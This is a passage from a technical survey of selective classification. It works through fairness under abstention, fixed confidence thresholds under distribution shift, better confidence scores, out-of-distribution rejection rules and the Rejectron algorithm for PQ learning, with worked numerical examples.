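In the bird pictures, the same confidence meant different things for different backgrounds, and equal acceptance rates would not have helped with that. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021), by Lee and colleagues, addresses this problem with FSCS, one of the two methods that Yin and colleagues compared with FAN.

Sufficiency requires that, once we know the classifier's score, we learn nothing more about the label from a person's group. If 80% of people with a score of 0.8 are positive in one group, 80% of people with that score must be positive in the others. Lee and colleagues prove that when sufficiency holds, abstention improves performance in every group. This is easiest to see when the confidence score equals the chance of a right answer, because a group's accuracy is then the average score of its answered cases. A stricter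 threshold removes the lowest scores, so the average rises.

Lee and colleagues derive an upper bound on the conditional mutual information between label and group, which they use to bring a classifier closer to sufficiency. This mutual information measures how much the group still reveals about the label once the classifier's information is known, and it is zero when sufficiency holds. Their method aims to reduce the gap between groups in precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) at every level of coverage, so it measures fairness on answered cases.

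Two groups can satisfy sufficiency and still have different accuracies. If one group has mostly scores of 0.95 and the other mostly 0.75, their accuracies can differ by 20 points. Sufficiency is also hard to check on a sample, because the lender needs enough labelled people from each group at each score level, so the 100 cases from the smaller group have to be divided further by score.

A shift that affects only one group can break fairness that held on the training sample. Suppose the odds of having a disease halve in one group, while its symptoms stay the same. A score of 0.8 used to correspond to odds of 4 to 1 in both groups. In the first group the odds are now 2 to 1, so only 67% of members with that score have the disease, compared with 80% in the other group.

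### Withholding uncertain or unfair predictions

Abstaining on uncertain predictions doesn't reliably reduce gaps in acceptance rates either. Suppose a classifier accepts 40 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. If it abstains on 10 acceptances and 10 rejections in each group, the acceptance rates among the remaining people become 37.5% and 12.5%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 25. If it instead abstains on 2 acceptances and 18 rejections in the second group, that group's rate becomes 22.5% and the gap shrinks to 15 points. Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on how many people in each group have scores just above and just below the decision boundary.

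*FairlyUncertain* found this kind of unpredictability on its five classification datasets. As models abstained more often, the gap in positive predictions sometimes grew and sometimes shrank, much as it did when they abstained at random. Some of its results for predicting income from US survey data are below.

| Method | Error rate | Gap in positive predictions | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 22% | 18 points | 100% |
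| Random abstention | 22% | 17 points | 88% |
| Abstention on uncertain predictions | 18% | 19 points | 83% |
| No abstention, thresholds adjusted for equal rates | 23% | 3 points | 100% |

The third row uses the method with the lowest error rate. The gaps in the first three rows differ by less than the variation between runs. Adjusting the thresholds closed most of the gap but added one error per 100 people. So a user who only wants equal acceptance rates may not need abstention, and one who wants abstention to improve accuracy needs a separate fairness requirement. The benchmark's main experiments don't test whether these results hold when the population changes.

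Lenders and colleagues add such a requirement by looking for predictions that seem unfair as well as uncertain. Their method, IFAC, searches held-out data for patterns such as a classifier predicting low incomes for black women in their thirties who work in management but not for others of the same age and occupation. It keeps a pattern only if the difference is statistically significant and the classifier mostly makes the opposite prediction for the comparison group.

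IFAC then checks each person who fits a pattern. In the income experiment, it finds the ten most similar white men in the training data and the ten most similar people outside that group, and compares how many in each set have high incomes. If the shares differ by more than 30 percentage points, it treats the prediction as unfair. It withholds unfair predictions that the classifier is confident about and flips the uncertain ones. Reviewers can see the pattern and the comparison. In one example, many of the similar white men had more education and worked longer hours than the woman being checked, so a reviewer might well let the prediction of low income stand.

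Lenders and colleagues evaluated both methods on test data, with each set to answer about 80% of cases. On the income task, a random forest's accuracy was 78% without abstention, 83% with ordinary abstention, which withholds uncertain predictions, and 80% with IFAC. The false negative rate on this task is the share of people with high incomes whom the classifier predicts to have low ones. The largest gap in this rate between groups was about 40 percentage points with ordinary abstention and 20 with IFAC. Ordinary abstention had lowered the rate for white men and raised it for other groups. When the task was to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, IFAC was as accurate as ordinary abstention and again had smaller gaps between groups, but the improvement was smaller than on the income task.

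These rates cover only answered cases, and IFAC can improve them without giving anyone a better prediction. If the classifier wrongly predicts low incomes for 50 of 100 high-earning women, the false negative rate is 50%. Withholding 25 of those predictions lowers it to 25/75, or 33%, but the classifier still predicts a high income for only 50 women. Whether the 25 women whose predictions were withheld benefit depends on the reviewers. Lenders and colleagues see the review as the most important part of their method, but they leave user studies to later work. They drew the test cases from the same datasets as the training cases, so they did not test whether the patterns hold in a different population.

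### Abstaining when the evidence rules out both answers

O'Neill and Costello object that a confidence threshold withholds predictions most often from small groups, because a model has less evidence about them. Their classifier instead abstains only where there is enough evidence to reject both possible predictions for people with identical features.

For each combination of features, the classifier starts by treating all rates of positives as equally likely, then updates on the observed labels. It then checks whether a new sample of the same size could plausibly be all positive or all negative. If 3 of 6 people are positive, both are plausible, so the classifier still makes a prediction, using the larger subgroups to which those people belong. If 50 of 100 are positive, as in the earlier example of identical people, neither is plausible, so it abstains. One such combination in Compas contains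 126 defendants, 45% of whom reoffended, but all three ordinary classifiers in the comparison predicted that none would.

This test has an odd consequence. By O'Neill and Costello's formula, at the significance level they use for Adult, the classifier would predict "negative" for a combination with 10 positives among 100 people. With 100 positives among 1,000, it would abstain, because so large a sample makes it practically certain that the rate isn't zero. The rate is 10% in both cases, and "negative" would be right for 90% of the people. So the classifier can abstain more as data accumulate, whereas El-Yaniv and Wiener's rules answer more. This may help to explain why it abstains on 50.4% of the people in Adult, all of whom belong to just 63 large combinations. (O'Neill and Costello conclude that the recorded features are insufficient for reliable predictions about much of that population.)

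They compare accuracy on the people for whom their classifier makes a prediction:

| Dataset | People per combination | Their classifier | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 33 | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| Bank Marketing | 10 | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| Compas | 3.6 | 77.6% | 68.7% |

O'Neill and Costello's classifier had access to the labels of everyone in this comparison, while the others had trained on 80% of them. They attribute its large advantage on Compas to a better treatment of small samples. But a classifier that memorised the most common label in each combination would show the same trend, because the fewer people share a combination, the more often its most common label is right for them, and it is always right when only one person has the combination.

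O'Neill and Costello argue that their method can't overfit in the usual sense, because small samples lead to wide ranges of plausible rates. They also argue that splitting the data would break up the combinations of features they want to study. Since a dataset may mix different places and periods, they limit how certain the classifier can become about large combinations. They don't measure accuracy or fairness on new people, and leave a held-out evaluation to future work. For a person with a new combination of features, they propose trying each label and checking whether all the subgroup requirements can still be met. If only one label passes, the classifier predicts it. Otherwise, it abstains.

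## What happens to a fixed abstention rule when the data change?

Most of the experiments so far drew their training and test cases from the same dataset. But a hospital may buy a classifier whose makers chose the threshold using other hospitals' data, or keep the same threshold for years while its patients and equipment change.

### More errors, worse ranking or higher scores

With a fixed threshold, selective risk can rise because the classifier makes more errors, because its confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, or because its confidence scores rise, so fewer cases fall below the threshold. The table shows each change separately. It sorts the invented hospital's 1,000 cases by confidence into five groups of 200 and counts the errors in each group.

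| | Original | More errors | Worse ranking | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the least confident 200 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Errors in the next 200 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors in the middle 200 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Errors in the next 200 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Errors in the most confident 200 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| Cases below the fixed threshold | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Selective risk | 5% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
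| Coverage at which a new threshold gives 5% | 80% | 60% | none | 80% |

In the last column, the 100 cases that the rule still withholds contain 35 errors, which leaves 65 errors among 900 answers.

A new threshold completely cures the rise in scores. If the classifier makes more errors, a stricter threshold also brings the risk back to 5%, but the staff then have to handle 400 cases instead of 200. If the ranking is worse, a new threshold hardly helps. Withholding 400 cases gives a risk of 8.3%, and withholding 600 or even 800 gives 8%. The hospital would need a different score or a different classifier. (Choosing a new threshold also takes data from the new setting, including labels if the aim is a particular risk.)

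Real shifts usually mix these changes. All three happened in the hospital's second year.

Scores can also fall, which usually lowers selective risk and increases the staff's workload. Scores that stay the same when the evidence gets worse are more dangerous. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested this with a Gemini model on questions about videos. When the model received only a third of the frames, its confidence changed only modestly, so a fixed threshold would let through nearly as many answers as before.

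### Frozen thresholds in medical tests

*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) measured what happens when a threshold moves to new data unchanged. The system classifies photographs of the back of the eye by averaging the votes of several networks. Its developers used validation images to set a threshold for 95% accuracy, then applied it to their own test images and to two outside collections, JSIEC and RFMiD. Per 1,000 images, the results come to:

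| Images | Answered | Wrong answers | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | 880 | 47 | 94.7% |
| JSIEC | 670 | 100 | 85.0% |
| RFMiD | 590 | 198 | 66.5% |

The scores moved in the cautious direction, and the system withheld 41% of the RFMiD images, compared with 12% of its own images, but it still gave four times as many wrong answers. Higher scores therefore can't explain the failure, which must come from more errors, worse ranking or both. A clinic using this system would at least notice the jump in withheld images, whereas in the invented hospital the number withheld fell.

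Many medical studies do not test their abstention rules on changed data. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a brain tumour scan classifier that was right on about 96.3% of all test scans, and on 98.0% after withholding the least certain 5%. Those 5% must have contained about half of all the errors, so the uncertainty score ranked the scans very well. But the test included no atypical or degraded scans, and the researchers call the threshold a candidate, "not a validated decision rule". The eye classifier also came very close to its target on its own test set. Reporting the brain-scan results separately for each of the dataset's three sources, as the researchers suggest, would be an easy first check.

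### The distance from a perfect ranking

To study why selective classifiers fall short, Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare them with a perfect ranking that puts every right answer above every wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy without abstention is $a$, a perfect ranking has an accuracy of $a/c$ at coverage $c$, or 100% if $c$ is below $a$. The selective classification gap is the difference between this and the actual accuracy of the answers:

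$$\Delta(c) = \min\{1,\ a/c\} - \mathrm{acc}(c).$$

In the hospital's original sample, $a = 90\%$ and $c = 80\%$, so a perfect ranking would make no errors. The actual accuracy is 95%, a gap of 5 points. In the second year, $a = 85\%$ and $c = 88\%$. A perfect ranking would reach 96.6% accuracy, but the actual accuracy is 86.4%, so the gap has doubled to about 10 points.

Rabanser and Papernot list five contributors to the gap:

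- Noise in the labels, which makes even the best possible prediction wrong sometimes.
- A classifier that falls short of the best possible prediction.
- Ranking error, meaning the accuracy lost by answering the wrong selection of inputs.
- Chance variation in a finite test sample.
- A remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift.

Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the gap by adding these terms, but the bound seems to need a correction. Suppose every case has a 30% chance of being positive and the classifier always answers "positive". At 30% coverage the gap is 70 points, but the paper's terms for noise, the classifier's shortfall and ranking total only 30, because the shortfall as the paper defines it is zero here. Measuring the shortfall as accuracy lost relative to the best possible prediction adds the missing 40 points. With that correction, noise and the shortfall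 always cover the whole gap, so the ranking term counts some of the same loss again. Rabanser and Papernot caution that the terms interact, so it is better to read them as a list of things to check than as shares of a total.

The list helps explain why recalibration often does little to reduce the gap. Recalibration adjusts scores so that, for example, answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. If it preserves the order of the scores, the model answers the same cases at each level of coverage, so the gap stays the same. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a common recalibration method, temperature scaling, made scores much better calibrated but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging changes the order of the scores.

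Rabanser and Papernot tested distribution shift on two interlocking crescents of artificial points, which they sheared, rotated and moved. They also tested photographs with artificial corruptions of increasing severity, and Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital. The shifts pushed accuracy further below what a perfect ranking would achieve, and on the corrupted photographs the gap grew with severity. That trend can't be checked on Camelyon17, which has only one change of hospital. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that under shift, abstention "no longer isolates easy inputs" and the classifiers become confidently wrong.

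### Lost accuracy or lost ranking?

A wider gap doesn't by itself show that the ranking has got worse. Whenever coverage is below the classifier's overall accuracy, the gap equals the selective risk, so it also grows if the classifier simply makes more errors. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, use a measure that largely removes this effect:

$$\mathrm{NAURC} = \frac{\mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}^*}{r - \mathrm{AURC}^*}.$$

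AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. AURC$^*$ is its value for a perfect ranking, and $r$ is the classifier's error rate without abstention, which is also the AURC of a random ranking. The result is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. The numerator is Rabanser and Papernot's gap, averaged over all levels of coverage. For the invented hospital, the two measures are as follows:

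| | Average gap | Normalised measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.029 | 0.31 |
| More errors | 0.040 | 0.29 |
| Worse ranking | 0.079 | 0.83 |
| Higher scores | 0.029 | 0.31 |

The extra errors alone raise the average gap by more than a third but barely affect the normalised measure. The higher scores affect neither measure, because both average over every possible threshold. A classifier can therefore do equally well on both measures before and after a shift, even if its threshold is now in the wrong place.

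Cattelan and Silva tested 84 image classifiers on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by the original procedure. The normalised measure was worse on the new photographs for every classifier. On the original photographs, less accurate classifiers ranked their own answers less well, and the results on the new photographs followed the same pattern, as did the results of six of the classifiers on artificially corrupted images. Cattelan and Silva therefore attribute the decline to the fall in accuracy.

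The two papers disagree less than they first appear to. Rabanser and Papernot's gap includes both extra errors and worse ranking, and Cattelan and Silva also found worse ranking under shift, which they attribute to lower accuracy. In their account, a classifier whose accuracy drops from 81% to 70% ranks its answers worse than before, but about as well as one that was always 70% accurate.

We don't yet know whether some shifts damage the ranking more than the fall in accuracy would predict. Cattelan and Silva found little sign of this on ImageNet and its variants. The result could be different at a new hospital, but Rabanser and Papernot's Camelyon17 curves can't tell us because they don't separate damage to the ranking from the fall in accuracy.

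Cattelan and Silva also calculated how much coverage would have to fall for a ResNet-50 network to regain its original accuracy of 80.8%. The table's last column, which is not from the paper, gives the coverage that a perfect ranking would allow.

| Test images | Accuracy on all images | Coverage with plain confidence | Coverage with a tuned score | Coverage with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
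| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 86.3% |
| Corrupted, level 2 of 5 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 58.6% | 72.9% |

Finding these coverage levels required labels for the shifted images. The levels show what the best new threshold could achieve, and the old threshold could do much worse.

### Repairing the confidence score

The tuned score in that table comes from Cattelan and Silva, who tried to fix poor confidence rankings without retraining the classifier. One of their classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL, was accurate, but its original confidence score separated correct from incorrect answers so poorly that its selective risk never fell below 5%, however many answers it withheld. With the tuned score, its selective risk fell to 2% while it still answered 55% of the images.

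The repair uses the network's logits, the raw outputs (one per class) that the softmax function turns into probabilities. It subtracts their mean, divides them by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result as the confidence score. This measure has one adjustable setting, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to tune it well on ImageNet. The best methods noticeably improved 58 of the 84 classifiers. Cattelan and Silva tuned the score only on the original ImageNet photographs, but the improvements were similar on ImageNetV2. Part of the problem under shift can therefore come from a confidence score that was already poor, which a user can check for before deployment.

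In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) propose an even simpler score that needs no tuning, the margin between the two largest logits. They object to softmax probabilities because rescaling the logits can change how the images rank, even though it doesn't change the predictions. Suppose a four-class model produces logits of (2, 0, 0, 0) for one image and (2, 0.5, −5, −5) for another. Softmax gives the top class 71% for the first image and 82% for the second. If we multiply all the logits by four, the probabilities become 99.90% and 99.75%, so the order reverses. The margins go from 2 and 1.5 to 8 and 6, so the first image always ranks higher.

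Liang and colleagues want one score to handle three kinds of error: ordinary errors, errors on altered inputs, and errors on inputs from classes the classifier doesn't know. (They call the unknown classes "label shift", which usually means something else.) Any answer the classifier gives for an unknown class is wrong, so it can avoid an error only by withholding. They tested an image network called EVA on ImageNet photographs, then added corrupted photographs and pictures of unknown classes. The table shows selective risk averaged first over all levels of coverage, then only over coverage of 10% or less, where the network answers only the inputs it is most confident about.

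| Test images | Confidence, all levels | Margin, all levels | Confidence, top tenth | Margin, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Original and corrupted | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Original and unknown classes | 12.6% | 11.7% | 13.1% | 1.0% |
| All three | 6.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 0.3% |

The margin makes the most difference among the most confident answers. When the data included unknown classes and answers were ranked by plain confidence, the most confident tenth was less reliable than the average over all levels, so a stricter threshold could have made the answers worse. The last row shows little about unknown classes because only 1.7% of its images belong to them, compared with 26% in the row above.

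The advantage didn't carry over to the other tasks. On wildlife photographs from new locations, the two scores had almost the same average risk, and plain confidence had lower risk in the top-ranked tenth of predictions (1.4% against 1.8%). On product reviews by new users, plain confidence was slightly better overall. Liang and colleagues compare only rankings and leave the choice of threshold to later work, so their results don't show how a fixed threshold would have performed.

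### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

Heng and Soh start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier's answer is right and that it is wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ describe how inputs are distributed among the right answers and $p_w(x)$ how they are distributed among the wrong ones. By the lemma, the best score is the ratio

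$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.$$

For each kind of input, divide its share of the right answers by its share of the wrong ones. A rule that withholds the inputs with the lowest ratios lets through the fewest wrong answers of any rule that withholds the same share of right answers. For example, if blurred pictures make up 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, their ratio is 1/6, and withholding them removes 60% of the errors but also 10% of the right answers.

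By Bayes' theorem, this ratio equals a constant times the odds that the answer to $x$ is right. It therefore ranks inputs exactly as Chow's rule does and, like that rule, would remain optimal under pure covariate shift if the true probabilities were known.

Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from distances. They run the classifier on labelled training cases and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong. One version uses the network's internal features to measure the distance $u$ from a new input to the nearest right cases and the distance $v$ to the nearest wrong ones. Its score is $\log(v/u)$, which is 1.1 when $u = 2$ and $v = 6$, and −1.1 when the distances are swapped. A second version fits normal distributions to the right and the wrong cases of each class. Heng and Soh prove that both scores give the best ranking under certain assumptions, for example that the features follow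 those normal distributions for the second score, or that the number of cases grows without limit for the nearest-neighbour score. Both versions need the classifier to have made some mistakes on the labelled cases.

Adding one of the distance scores to the margin of Liang and colleagues gave the best results. The table shows the normalised measure for two image classifiers on ImageNet and several of its variants, including sketches and corrupted photographs. One classifier, CLIP, matches images to text descriptions, and the other, EVA, is a conventional classifier.

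| Score | CLIP, seven test sets | EVA, four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.387 | 0.264 |
| Margin | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| Margin and nearest neighbours | 0.163 | 0.166 |
| Margin and normal distributions | 0.177 | 0.157 |

The margin alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the improvement over plain confidence with either classifier. The distance scores add less, and which works better depends on the classifier. The shifted test sets also contain original images, so these averages probably understate how hard the shifted images are. On Amazon reviews, the best combination improved the measure only from 0.401 to 0.387.

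A nearest-neighbour score may not need many labels. On the original ImageNet images, the combined score was as good as the margin alone when Heng and Soh used 0.1% of the labelled images, about one per class, and better when they used 1%. But choosing a more accurate classifier can matter as much as choosing a better score. On the four test sets used for both CLIP and EVA, the average selective risk over all levels of coverage was 6.4% for CLIP with its best score and 5.4% for EVA with plain confidence.

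### Inputs from unknown classes

If a photograph shows something absent from the classifier's training data, confidence may be no guide to whether the answer is right. Suppose a network trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of an animal that has a 90% chance of being a fox, a 9% chance of being a cat and a 1% chance of being a dog. The network divides all the probability between cat and dog, so even a perfectly trained one returns "cat" with 90% confidence. For a blurred picture with a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog, it returns "cat" with 60% confidence. A rule that abstains below 80% confidence therefore answers "cat" for the first picture, where that answer has a 9% chance of being right, and abstains on the second, where it has a 60% chance.

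Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) give an extreme version of this example in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. If all the known classes are equally likely for an input, confidence is one divided by the number of known classes, however likely an unknown class is, so no confidence threshold can separate inputs with a 1% chance of being from an unknown class from those with a 99% chance.

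They derive the rule that would be best if all the probabilities were known. Let $P_{\text{in}}$ be the distribution of familiar inputs and $P_{\text{out}}$ that of unfamiliar ones. Withholding a familiar input costs $c_{\text{in}}$, answering an unfamiliar one costs $c_{\text{out}}$, and a wrong answer on a familiar input costs $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$. The best rule withholds when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\Big(1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\Big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} \;>\; c_{\text{in}}.$$

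The left side is the expected loss from answering and the right side is the loss from withholding, both divided by how common $x$ is among familiar inputs. If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, only the chance of error matters, as in Chow's rule. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.2$, an input that has only a 2% chance of error but is equally common among familiar and unfamiliar inputs gives a left side of 0.014 + 0.2 = 0.214, so the rule withholds. An input that has a 10% chance of error but is twenty times as common among familiar inputs as among unfamiliar ones gives 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.08, so the rule answers.

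Liang and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch none of the errors on familiar ones. A detector that also withheld answers on every corrupted image would discard many correct answers, since ResNet-50 still classified 59% of the level-2 corrupted images correctly.

The ratio $P_{\text{out}}/P_{\text{in}}$ is hard to estimate in practice because nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore plug estimates into the formula. Their simplest method replaces the ratio with an existing score of unfamiliarity, computed only from familiar data. They tested two such scores on ImageNet, mixing its photographs with equal numbers of unfamiliar images from eight other sources. One score, the residual, measures how much of an image's internal features lies outside the patterns common in familiar images. The other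 measures the overall size of the features. Each figure below is a risk averaged over all levels of coverage, with answers on unfamiliar images weighted three times as heavily as ordinary errors.

| Unfamiliar images | Plain confidence | Plug-in rule, residual | Plug-in rule, feature size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.241 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Scenes (Places) | 0.227 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
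| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The residual version beat plain confidence on five of the eight sources and lost on the other three, while the feature-size version lost on all eight. But when the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, the feature-size version beat plain confidence in all 17 reported comparisons. The formula is the same in every case, so the difference comes from how well each score approximates the ratio for a particular network and kind of unfamiliar image.

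Another of their methods learns the ratio from an unlabelled mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, such as a system might collect in use. When the unfamiliar test images came from the same source as those in the training mix, this method performed best on five of seven test sets. When they came from a different source, it performed best in only three of ten comparisons, and methods trained without unfamiliar images often did better. Narasimhan and colleagues think the mismatch between sources probably led to poor estimates of the ratio.

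## Can abstention protect against test data of any kind?

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for a learner that always has an unlabelled sample of the inputs it will receive in use. The guarantee puts no limit on how these inputs differ from the training inputs. They could come from another hospital, or from a spammer who has studied the classifier and sends only pictures it gets wrong. However, one fixed function from the hypothesis class must determine the label of every input, both in training and in use.

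In what Goldwasser and colleagues call PQ learning, the learner receives labelled training inputs from a distribution $P$ and unlabelled test inputs from another distribution $Q$, and returns a classifier $f$ and an abstention rule $g$. The learner has to be able to abstain because the training data may contain nothing that resembles the test inputs. It also has to see the test inputs before it settles on the abstention rule. Even if a classifier is wrong on only one picture in 1,000, a spammer who finds that picture can send it 1,000 times. The learner needs the whole batch to detect this, because each copy looks normal on its own.

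### Errors on new cases, abstentions on old ones

With $f^*$ for the true labelling function, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{err}_Q = \Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[f(x)\neq f^*(x)\ \text{and}\ g(x)=1\big], \qquad \mathrm{rej}_P = \Pr_{x\sim P}\big[g(x)=0\big].$$

The first measure, like the one in conformal risk control, is the number of wrong answers as a share of all new cases, so it can be much lower than the selective risk.

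The limit applies to abstentions on $P$, although users have to deal with those on $Q$, because no method can promise few abstentions on $Q$. If the new inputs have nothing in common with the training inputs, the only safe policy may be to abstain on all of them. The limit on $P$ still excludes a rule that never answers, because the system has to keep answering the kind of case it was trained on.

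Abstention on $Q$ then depends on how far apart the two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{rej}_Q \leq \mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Suppose patients over 80 make up 1% of the training data and 30% of the new cases, and nothing else has changed. The distance is 0.29. A rule that abstains on 1% of $P$ could therefore abstain on up to 30% of the new cases, possibly all the patients over 80. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning where this kind of imbalance would do harm. Their example is software that infers gender from photographs and is inaccurate for dark-skinned people, probably because its developers trained it on light-skinned faces. They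 recommend collecting more diverse data or, in some cases, not using machine learning.

### How Rejectron chooses what to withhold

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier $f$ to the $n$ labelled training cases.
2. Search the hypothesis class for a function that agrees with $f$ on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the answered test inputs as possible.
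3. If the two disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, withhold answers wherever they disagree, then search again.
4. Stop when no function in the class disagrees with $f$ on more than that share.

Each round withholds more than $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ there are fewer than 20 rounds.

The search can use any program that finds the function with the fewest errors on a labelled dataset. The user gives it the training inputs with $f$'s labels, each repeated $n+1$ times, and the test inputs once each with the opposite of $f$'s labels. Disagreeing with $f$ on one training input adds $n+1$ errors, which is more than all the test inputs together can add. The program therefore finds a function that agrees with $f$ on every training input and disagrees with it on as many test inputs as the class allows.

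El-Yaniv and Wiener's unanimity rule withholds an answer if any hypotheses that fit the sample disagree, so in their example of two arcs it could answer only on the training points. Rejectron uses a hypothesis only if it disagrees on a substantial share of the test inputs, at least $\varepsilon$. If the test inputs come from the same two arcs and the sample is large, a line that fits the sample can change the labels of only the few test inputs that lie between neighbouring training points. That share is below $\varepsilon$ for every such line, so Rejectron answers everywhere.

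### What the theorem guarantees, and why

With $n$ training cases, $n$ test inputs and a hypothesis class of VC dimension $d$, set

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if Rejectron runs with $\varepsilon = \varepsilon^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error on $Q$ is at most $2\varepsilon^*$ and the abstention rate on $P$ at most $\varepsilon^*$, whatever $P$ and $Q$ are. For $\delta = 0.05$ the formula gives:

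| Training cases | Abstention on $P$, $d=1$ | Error on $Q$, $d=1$ | Abstention on $P$, $d=10$ | Error on $Q$, $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29% | 59% | 83% | no guarantee |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 19% | 29% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 6.3% | 9.9% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 6.8% |

To prove the error bound, suppose that $f$ is wrong on more than $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs when the search stops. The true function belongs to the class and agrees with $f$ on every training input, because $f$ fits the labels perfectly. It disagrees with $f$ on exactly the inputs that $f$ gets wrong. The search could therefore have chosen the true function, so it would not have stopped. This bounds the error on the test inputs at hand, and the factor of 2 allows for future inputs from $Q$.

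The abstention bound relies on the fact that every function Rejectron uses agrees with $f$ on all the training inputs, so the rule never abstains on them. As with the unanimity rule, the region where it abstains is therefore unlikely to contain a large share of $P$. Fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ functions determine that region, so if the class is simple, the proof needs to rule out only a limited variety of regions.

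A smaller $\varepsilon$ permits fewer errors but allows more functions, which let the withheld region pass between the training inputs without including them. The bound on abstention grows roughly as $d/(n\varepsilon)$, and the error and abstention bounds are about equal when $\varepsilon$ is near $\sqrt{d/n}$. At that point, a hundred times as much data reduces both bounds only about tenfold, whereas it reduces the error of an ordinary classifier without a shift about a hundredfold, because that error shrinks roughly as $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can do fundamentally better, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

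They prove a similar guarantee against an adversary who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and can replace any number of test inputs. The adversary can't exploit the abstention rule in the same way, because Rejectron chooses it only after seeing the replacements.

### A cluster far from the training data

Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with negative labels below 0.5 and positive labels above. Of the test inputs, 80% are spread the same way and 20% lie close to 3. The user sets $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

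If the class contains only thresholds that label everything above them positive, every threshold that fits the training data lies very close to 0.5. All of them label the cluster positive, so the search finds no disagreement there and Rejectron answers everything.

Now let the class contain all functions that are positive on up to two intervals and negative elsewhere. The fitted classifier might be positive from 0.5 to 1. Another function in the class is positive there and also from 2.9 to 3.1. The two agree on all the training inputs but disagree on 20% of the test inputs, so Rejectron withholds the cluster. Training labels alone can't show which class is right, because both fit them perfectly. The result depends on a label that nobody has seen:

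| True label near 3 | Thresholds | Unions of two intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Answers everything, no errors | Withholds 20%, no errors |
| Negative | Answers everything, 20% wrong | Withholds 20%, no errors |

The 20% error in the table doesn't contradict the theorem, because the true function in that case isn't a threshold. The guarantee holds only if the assumed class contains the true function. A wider class is more likely to contain it, but in this example widening the class raises the VC dimension from 1 to 4, which roughly doubles both bounds. With the class of all functions, Rejectron would withhold every test input that is not also a training input, including ordinary ones.

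Even with the right class, Rejectron does not abstain on small clusters. If only 3% of the test inputs were near 3, the disagreement would be below $\varepsilon$ and Rejectron would answer them all, possibly wrongly.

The number of test inputs that fall close together matters, as well as their distance from the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which the positives form a single interval and every training case is negative, as when a platform has no examples yet of the images it wants to block. The interval could then lie in any gap between two neighbouring training inputs. A rule that abstains in every gap containing more than $k$ test inputs and predicts "negative" everywhere else makes at most $k$ errors.

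### A fixed price for each abstention

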